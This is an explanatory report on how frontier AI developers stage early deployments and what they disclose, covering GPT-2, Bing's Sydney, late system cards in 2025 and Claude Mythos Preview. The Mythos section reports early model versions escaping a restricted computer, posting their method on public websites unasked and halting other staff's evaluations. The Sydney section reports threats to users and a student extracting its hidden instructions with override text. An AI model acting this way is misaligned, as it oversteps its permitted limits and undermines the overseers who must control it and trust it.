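# Disclosure in staged early deployments of frontier AI models

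## What is a staged early deployment?

A staged early deployment is the use of a new AI model by a limited group, or in a limited form, before the model is generally available. A model is generally available when any eligible customer can use it on standard terms. Staged early deployment is common among companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. An early stage can last a few days or most of a year. During that time, the developer and a few chosen outsiders know things about the model that nobody else does, so everyone else depends on what they publish.

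### The usual stages

Developers skip steps and overlap them, but the order is roughly as follows.

The first stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model under company rules. The developer normally publishes nothing at this point. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which only a select group inside the company knows that the model exists, even after training has finished. Anything the public learns about this period usually comes later, from documents that accompany a release.

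In external testing, researchers, security specialists or government bodies examine the model under contracts that limit what they may do with it and often what they may say about it. The developer typically publishes a summary of their findings when the model comes out.

Partner access goes to outside organisations that want the model for their own work. The developer usually announces the programme and may name some members, but the contracts stay private. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to customers in its Daybreak program, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Microsoft began offering the model through its own Limited Access Program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a select group of Google's cloud customers in April 2026 (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

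A public preview is open to nearly anyone, under a label such as "preview", "beta" or "experimental" that warns users to expect changes. Users can normally read technical documentation and prices, and sometimes a safety report. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), for instance, list xAI's Grok 4.7 as a preview on 30 September and as generally available "for production use" on 27 October.

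General availability normally brings the fullest documentation. GPT-6 Astra reached this stage on Amazon's model-hosting service on 8 September, five days after the Daybreak launch, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). But a "generally available" model may still be open only to eligible customers. Google Cloud uses the term for a cybersecurity version of its Gemini 4 Neon model, which only customers on an allowlist can use, and only for approved defensive work.

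### The documents, and the thing they describe

The main public record of a model is its system card, the developer's report on capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a "model card", a term from a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI compares the model's alignment (roughly, how well it behaves as intended) with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also explains that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can face different safeguards when they ask the same question.

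A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, set before any particular model arrives, on how it will assess severe risks and what it will require before going further. Constellation Research calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability, which is a level in OpenAI's framework. A system card reports how the developer applied its framework to one model, so readers need both documents to check whether the developer kept to its rules.

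Both documents describe a model at one moment, and models change. A snapshot is one fixed state of a model, saved at a given point in training or service, and one product name can refer to several snapshots over time. On OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, the "default snapshot" has the same name as the model, with no date. A tester can't tell from that name alone whether a colleague is using the same snapshot three months later.

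### GPT-2 and the origin of the term

The AI field began using the phrase "staged release" with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It released a much smaller version instead, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

OpenAI had built four versions with different numbers of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. (A model's weights are a file of these values, and anyone with the file can run the model.) Larger versions wrote more convincing text. OpenAI planned to release the smallest first and use what people learned from it to decide about the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) records the steps.

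| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A blog post and a research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, and a basic method for detecting the model's text |
| August | 774 million | A blog post, the first edition of the report, and a template contract for sharing models |
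| November | 1.5 billion | A blog post with findings, an updated report and documentation, and a stronger detector |

The May step let outsiders study text written by the largest model six months before they could run the model themselves.

Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin had early access to the larger versions. Under the partnership contract, as Solaiman and colleagues summarise it, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was limited. OpenAI published these terms, so readers of the partners' research could see the restrictions on what the partners could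 publish.

The partners' work informed OpenAI's decision. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. Middlebury's results weighed against release. Its researchers trained the model further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

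The delay may not have prevented much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a team at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that it could. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field what it called "a test case of a full staged release process". In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the initial reaction among academics in language processing as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. Others thought the delay was a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

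### From smaller weights to limited access

Withholding the larger versions of a model is a crude way to control a technology. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including useful tasks. And once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back, stop them from sharing it, or prevent them from retraining it. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" and contrasts it with structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it remotely, without getting the information needed to copy or alter it.

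Structured access needs two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's behaviour or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering or rebuilding the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. Approved users reached it through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, and OpenAI classed proposed uses as generally safe, forbidden, or to be decided case by case. OpenAI could monitor use, cut off users who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

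Shevlane acknowledges the concern that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Shevlane also argues that giving everyone the weights lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. Structured access need not mean secrecy, in Shevlane's view, because outside researchers could test a hosted model without receiving a copy. Such tests require the developer's cooperation, however, whereas anyone who downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 can still test the same file today. Outsiders using a hosted model see only what the interface returns and must rely on the developer for any other information about it.

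Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, arranged the options along a gradient with six levels:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, through a simple interface such as a website
4. cloud-based or API access
5. downloadable
6. fully open, with training data and other components included

Staged release fits a little awkwardly on the gradient because it is a movement through the other levels over time. For example, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Developers can also choose whether to restrict access to selected people at several points on the gradient.

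Solaiman also separates access to the model from the release of material for analysing its risks, such as test results and details of the training data. A company can give millions of people access to a model and publish little about its testing, or publish a long report on a model that almost nobody can use.

"Staged release" lost its precise meaning as hosting became normal. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Staged release*, the term for GPT-2 meant releasing weaker weights before stronger ones. For hosted models, it loosely means limiting the deployment at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. The developer might begin with a weaker version, with few users, or with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). Stein-Perlman uses "release" only for use outside the company, but lets "deployment" include purely internal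 use. This report also uses "deployment" in that wider sense, though statutes have their own definitions.

### Does staging help?

Staged deployment is useful because testing before release never finds every fault, and a fault does less damage when it reaches a few hundred people than when it reaches a hundred million. A small group is also easier to monitor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that a staged release is a good time for independent audits, and that a neutral board should choose the early users. One reason is that testers who owe their access to the developer may fear losing it if they share unflattering results. A board could also pick a wider range of users, though some uses would still go unseen. These benefits depend on somebody looking for faults during the early stage and on the findings being able to change the next one. If general availability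 follows on a fixed date whatever testers find, the preview is closer to a marketing schedule than to a staged deployment.

Stein-Perlman doubts that staging matters much for most models, because new releases rarely advance the frontier by a large step. If a developer also assesses risks well, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse, staging seems superfluous, though Stein-Perlman's impression was that no company was yet doing all of these things very well. Staging becomes more important once "smallish advances in capabilities could enable catastrophic misuse", or where developers are bad at assessing risks beforehand or at blocking misuse afterwards. Stein-Perlman tentatively recommends releasing frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or giving fuller access only to users whom the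 company trusts or can watch closely.

When Stein-Perlman wrote the post, models had not reached the warning signs for dangerous capabilities. A model with critical cybersecurity capability looks very much like the case Stein-Perlman had in mind, so the argument for staging is stronger in 2026 than it was then. But five days between a first launch and general availability on a major cloud service may not be long enough to learn anything.

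### What "preview" can mean in a contract

Some early stages have little to do with the model's risks. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden, a catalogue from which businesses choose AI models. *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an invitation-only offer covering GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Approved customers could use the models for development and internal testing, but not to run live products or services. Google promised not to train foundation models on customers' inputs or outputs. OpenAI expected general availability in the coming weeks but gave no date.

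Yet GPT-6 Astra had been generally available on Amazon's service for six weeks, so companies could build live products on the model there but not through Google's preview. For Astra at least, "preview" probably described the state of Google's new service rather than any doubt about the model. A preview that bars production use also can't reveal faults that appear only with real customers.

Sources described the arrangement differently. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) called it a private preview. *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* (Morange), Google's monthly summary for customers, presented the arrangement as making Google the only cloud provider of its size to offer all three leading closed models, and left out the restrictions.

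### A checklist for disclosure

Because the labels are so uninformative, it is more useful to ask what a developer has disclosed about each stage. Eight items cover most of what an outsider would need to know. The GPT-2 release drew criticism, but at least some information is available for every item.

| Item | What an outsider needs to know | GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Which model and which snapshot each group has | Four versions, identified by size |
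| Dates | When each group got access, and when each document appeared | A month-by-month timeline |
| Users | Who they are and who chose them | The public for released versions; four named institutions, chosen by OpenAI, for early research |
| Purpose | What users may do, and what the developer hopes to learn | Partner research on misuse, detection, human responses and bias |
| Safeguards | Which protections apply to which users | Contract terms for partners; no control over weights once released |
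| Test results | What testers found, and on which version | Credibility scores and detection rates by version; examples of bias |
| Incidents | Misuse or failures during the stage | Online discussion of misuse, but no strong evidence of it |
| Next step | What comes next, and what would change the plan | In August: the largest version in "a few months", unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |

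## What happened when models reached users before their documentation did?

A system card is most useful when it appears on the day people get access to the model. People had been using several prominent models for weeks before the system cards appeared. The first big case was GPT-4, which reached the public inside Microsoft's search engine before OpenAI announced it.

### GPT-4 as "the new Bing"

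On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a "limited preview" of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. Anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list, and Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. In its launch post, the company said that Bing ran on a "new, next-generation OpenAI large language model", more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. It used the name "Prometheus model" for its techniques for working with OpenAI's model. Microsoft also promised "improved safety" and listed problems that staff were working on, such as misinformation, but the post included no test results.

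The trade press had been guessing since the start of February that the model behind the new Bing was GPT-4. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI avoided the name, and Neowin (2023) noted that Microsoft would speak only of Prometheus and a next-generation model. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, 35 days after the Bing launch. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing was running on GPT-4, "which we've customized for search" (Virtualization Review, 2023). It added that anyone who had used the preview had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft the previous summer.

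### Sydney

Within days of the launch, users found that long conversations with the chatbot could become very strange. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for an earlier version. Its replies included declarations of love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, threats against a user who had published its hidden instructions, and a murder accusation against an Associated Press reporter.

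Those hidden instructions were the closest thing the public had to documentation, and the first detailed public account of how Microsoft had customised the model. A Stanford student extracted them on 8 February by typing text that overrode the chatbot's rules, and Microsoft confirmed about a week later that they were genuine. They contained the name Sydney and an order not to reveal it.

Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It said that long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended. That is a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain why a trial period had failed to reveal the problem.

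Testers complained about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot during a trial period. In November 2022, a user posted on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving and had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Semafor found that another user had wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and that the customer service representative who answered the forum post did not seem to know what it was about. Fortune (2023) found that users in India had such encounters months before Roose's conversation made the front page. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had written that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later conceded that the team had missed some cases.

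Microsoft then said that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. It had not mentioned these tests at launch, and Semafor's reporter argued that the company's own transparency principle required it to do so at the very least. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them before the release. Both accounts can be true, because a company can test carefully in the laboratory and still have nobody reading the forum where its testers report problems.

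Microsoft's own supplier, OpenAI, had also warned it to go slowly because the inaccurate and strange responses might take time to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). That report appeared in June. At the launch in February, users saw only the promise of improved safety.

### The trial in India

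A more serious allegation is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the Indian public without the approval that its agreement with OpenAI required. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed powerful models before their first release or before their use in another product. Microsoft said in a description of its safety policies that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4.

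Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, alleged in a June 2024 New York Times article (republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told the safety board had not approved the test. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

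Much of this was second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after approval by "a predecessor to the safety board". That reference is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021. Microsoft later withdrew the main denial. Shaw acknowledged to the Times that the tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

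OpenAI's own directors seem to have been as poorly informed as the public. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, its reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Windows Central's summary, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, reports that an independent director learned of the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting, which Altman had attended without mentioning it. Another summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, adds that Altman had told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

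Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave related sworn testimony about a different model in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, another former director, made a similar accusation about that model, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The testimony makes it more believable that people could bypass the review board, but it doesn't settle anything about India.

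The basic claim about the Indian test is now well supported because Microsoft has conceded it. It is still unclear how large the test was and whether the hostile replies of November 2022 came from GPT-4 or one of the "earlier models". Nobody in India who received those replies could have known which model produced them, and about a year and a half passed before anyone told the public that it might have been GPT-4.

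### What OpenAI published with GPT-4

When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it named six of the organisations that had been building with it: Duolingo (language learning), Stripe (payments), Morgan Stanley (banking), Khan Academy (an education non-profit), the government of Iceland, and Be My Eyes, an app for people who are blind or have low vision. GPT-4 could interpret images, but Fortune reported that at first only Be My Eyes would offer this ability. The announcement described what the six organisations were doing with the model, but not when each had received it.

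OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test scores but withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used in training, how OpenAI assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. In 2019, by contrast, it had identified each version of GPT-2 by its number of parameters.

The accompanying system card was far more informative about risk. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called it "unusually explicit". The card described how specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks had tested early versions. It also stated that training had finished in August 2022, so OpenAI had spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model before announcing it.

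The GPT-4 system card covered two versions of the model: an early one with few safeguards and the one OpenAI was launching. It did not cover the version Microsoft had customised for Bing. More than a month after the Bing preview opened, its users had access to a long safety report on GPT-4 that contained no test results for the chatbot they had been using.

### The promises that developers made next

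In early 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had no obligation to publish a system card at any particular time. Over the next 15 months, the leading developers signed two sets of voluntary commitments that critics later used to judge them.

The first came from the White House in July 2023, when Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports would cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, with GPT-4 and its rivals given as examples of that frontier.

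In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, all signed. The commitments cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Three of the eight matter here:

- Commitment I is to assess a model's risks, including before deploying it.
- Commitment VII is to be publicly transparent about how the company is carrying out the earlier commitments. As Fortune (2025) explained, a company may hold back information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but should still share the details with its home government.
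- Commitment VIII is to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

Neither document sets a deadline for publication. Developers had plainly promised to report on their most powerful models, but a company that published three weeks late could say it had never promised a date. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models before their safety documents were ready.

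| Model | First public access | Status at that point | First safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing | 7 February 2023 | Limited preview | 14 March 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, covering other versions | 35 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | Open to subscribers paying $200 a month | 25 February 2025: system card | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | "Experimental" | 16 April 2025: short model card, expanded on 28 April | 22 days (34 to the expanded card) |
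| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Available to software developers | No system card; some safety scores on 14 May 2025 | 30 days to the scores |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Full launch for paying users | 20 August 2025: model card | 42 days |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled the release "experimental". It described the model as its most capable and said it led rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Paying subscribers got the model first, and within a week anyone with a free account could use it.

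Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, explained Google's missing model card to TechCrunch in early April. Doshi said an experimental release was a limited way to put a model out, get feedback and improve it before general availability. Google had already done safety testing, Doshi said, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The model did not become generally available until 17 June, so under the original plan the public would have used it for 84 days without a card.

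Fortune asked on 9 April whether this broke Google's promises, and reported concerns that the company was putting speed of deployment ahead of transparency. Google would not tell Fortune whether it had submitted the model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain. A week later the company published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called meagre. On 28 April it expanded the card to mention "third party external testers" but did not name them, according to a timeline from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Google did not name them in its later reports that spring either.

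In its June 2025 technical report, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an internal alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets such thresholds below the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protections, so this was a warning sign and did not mean that the model was dangerous. The timing still mattered because outsiders would have wanted to know about it in March.

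PauseAI then organised a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and published it on 29 August 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused the company of violating its safety commitments, as *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to set a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. The lack of such a timeline was the largest gap in the Seoul text.

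Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. But it confirmed that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the experimental version on 25 March, so the institute's work could not have informed the decision to release that version. The public learned this five months after the release.

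### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released two products without a system card in 2025, and the first case was much more serious than the second.

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that browses the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025 to subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The tool ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until 16 April. As with GPT-4 in Bing, people used a customised version of a major new model inside a product before they could use the model itself or read about it.

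OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended deep research to its cheaper plans. In effect, it treated its Pro subscribers as an early-access group and tied the card to the wider release. But those subscribers got access by paying $200, without being vetted, and the card contained information that mattered from the first day. In it, OpenAI rated deep research "medium" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. It warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It also said it was keeping the model out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of large-scale persuasion. OpenAI said it had done its testing before the Pro launch, so it presumably knew much of this by then.

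OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, to software developers only. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's improvements over GPT-4o made a safety report more important. A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and on the same day published a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3.

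In the meantime outsiders had done some testing of their own. Owain Evans, a researcher in Oxford and Berkeley, reported in April that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did. A system card might not have covered this, because it concerns what happens when customers retrain the model. Still, the finding supports Woodside's view that a model can present new risks without being the most capable on the market. (A dispute of the same month over Meta's Llama 4 was about something else: the version on a public leaderboard differed from the one that people could download.)

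### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and promoted it as the most intelligent model in the world. The day before, an earlier Grok had posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X. The new model came with benchmark scores and no safety document of any kind.

Researchers at rival companies were unusually blunt about the launch of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and said that other companies' release practices also had problems, but that those companies at least tested for dangers and recorded what they found. Both men had a competitive interest in criticizing xAI, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier, but they were right that Grok 4 lacked one. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser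 to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not publish the results at that point, so outsiders could not evaluate them.

Some people outside xAI did learn more, because Microsoft was deciding whether to offer Grok 4 on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's specialists attacked the model to find weaknesses, and the results were reportedly "ugly". On 8 August, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) summarised a report in The Verge that Microsoft had responded by choosing a private preview for selected customers instead of a full launch. By then, paying users had been able to use Grok 4 for a month without any documentation from xAI.

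The model card came out 12 days later. It covered how readily Grok 4 helped with harmful requests, how often it gave dishonest or flattering answers, and how much it knew about biology, chemistry and hacking. xAI finalised its safety framework the same day, more than three months after its own deadline. xAI did not publicly explain either delay.

### Do "experimental" and "not frontier" excuse a missing card?

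The commitments Google signed give its argument little support. The White House commitments apply to "public releases", with no exception for experimental ones, and a model that anyone can use with a free account is public in any ordinary sense. Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak to be covered, because it had announced that the model led the field. The Seoul commitments apply when a model is deployed, and they make no exception for previews either. They let a company withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information, but Doshi's explanation was about timing and relied on neither ground.

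Frequent changes to an experimental model are a reason to publish a short, dated card and then revise it, though they are also a better argument for waiting. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with updated versions in May and again in June, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. But Google published a short card and revised it between 16 and 28 April, well before general availability, so the changing model can't have been a real obstacle.

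PauseAI's case against Google is uneven. It says that Google broke the "spirit" of Commitment I by publishing its first safety report almost a month late, and "explicitly violated" Commitment VIII by not saying whether governments had taken part in testing. But Commitment I is about assessing risks, which Google said it had done before release. Late publication falls under Commitment VII, which has no deadline. The charge under Commitment VIII is stronger. Its words "if at all" mean that a company owes an explanation even when no government took part, and in April Google would not give a journalist any answer. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary, so a breach carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

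"Not a frontier model" is a much better excuse, because both documents use the frontier to define their scope. On a standard test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1, while Google had reported 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier, so GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the promises. But the promises themselves are weak, because the developer decides which of its models count as frontier models, and a cheaper model just behind the frontier may reach far more people than the most capable one.

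OpenAI could not have used the same excuse for deep research, which ran on its most advanced model and set a new high in OpenAI's own risk ratings. xAI had no excuse for Grok 4, because it had signed the Seoul commitments, it claimed to lead the field, and it did not call the launch a preview.

### Did the practice change?

Before 2026, developers had begun to publish documentation at launch for their largest releases. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025. It had used that sort of label in the spring to justify delaying documentation, but this time it published a model card at launch. It also said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access, and it named several private firms that had assessed the model. The parliamentarians had asked for much of this in August, although Google did not adopt the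 fixed timeline they wanted.

xAI published a card with Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, and the card contained unflattering results: the new model scored worse than Grok 4 on tests of dishonesty and flattery. But xAI also disclosed that it had been sending a growing share of its users' requests to early versions of Grok 4.1 since 1 November, without telling them. For those users the documentation was still up to 16 days late. The difference from July was that they had not known that there was anything to document.

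In 2026 Google again published a model card with a preview (Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February), and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra. Since January, a California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so timely disclosure in 2026 is weaker evidence of a voluntary norm than it would have been a year earlier.

xAI's commitment to the practice is the hardest to judge. The company issues model cards, but in April 2026 Musk, its chief executive, testified in the lawsuit against OpenAI and did not know what "safety cards" were, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's side had also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial.

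## What did Anthropic disclose and withhold about Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that almost nobody outside the company could use. The usual complaint from 2023 to 2025 had been that people could use a model before they could read about it. Anthropic decided against general availability mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix flaws in their own software first.

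| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | Nothing |
| Probably by March | Outside partners begin using the model | Nothing |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on leaked documents | The model's name, its cybersecurity risks and an outline of the release plan |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its access programme | A system card, a technical post and the names of 11 outside partners |
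| 22 May | Anthropic publishes an interim update | Totals of flaws found, reported and fixed |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Their industries, but not their names |
| 6 July | Anthropic's 90-day deadline for a public report passes | Apparently nothing new |

### Six weeks of private use

Most of the model's early history comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Because signs during training pointed to a large jump in ability, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models. During that time, a small group ran about a dozen quick checks for signs that the model might act against the company. The group found no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals" and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

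The checks missed the worst problems. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. When a researcher asked another early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone else's similar evaluations too. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions. It thinks the 24-hour limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that the tests didn't push the model hard enough in long working sessions, which worried Anthropic most.

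Some outsiders were also using early versions. Anthropic mentions "external pilot users" in the card and reports no serious alignment incidents among them, but it gives no dates. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch page, says many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so they started in March or a little earlier. It isn't clear whether the pilot users and the partners were the same organisations.

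The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began and 12 days before the announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a public data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and closed the store. It also confirmed that "a small group of early access customers" was testing its most capable model so far.

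The leaked draft contained much of the later plan. It described the model as expensive to run, not ready for general release and far ahead of others in cybersecurity, and it proposed giving defenders a head start. So Anthropic had settled on the argument for a restricted release before the leak drew attention. That timing is only weak evidence against the later charge that the warnings were marketing, because the draft was itself publicity.

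### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. The outside partners listed on its launch page were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. All of these organisations had to use the model for defensive security work, such as scanning their own code or open-source software for flaws.

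Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes). Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and on whatever it could disclose about the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made.

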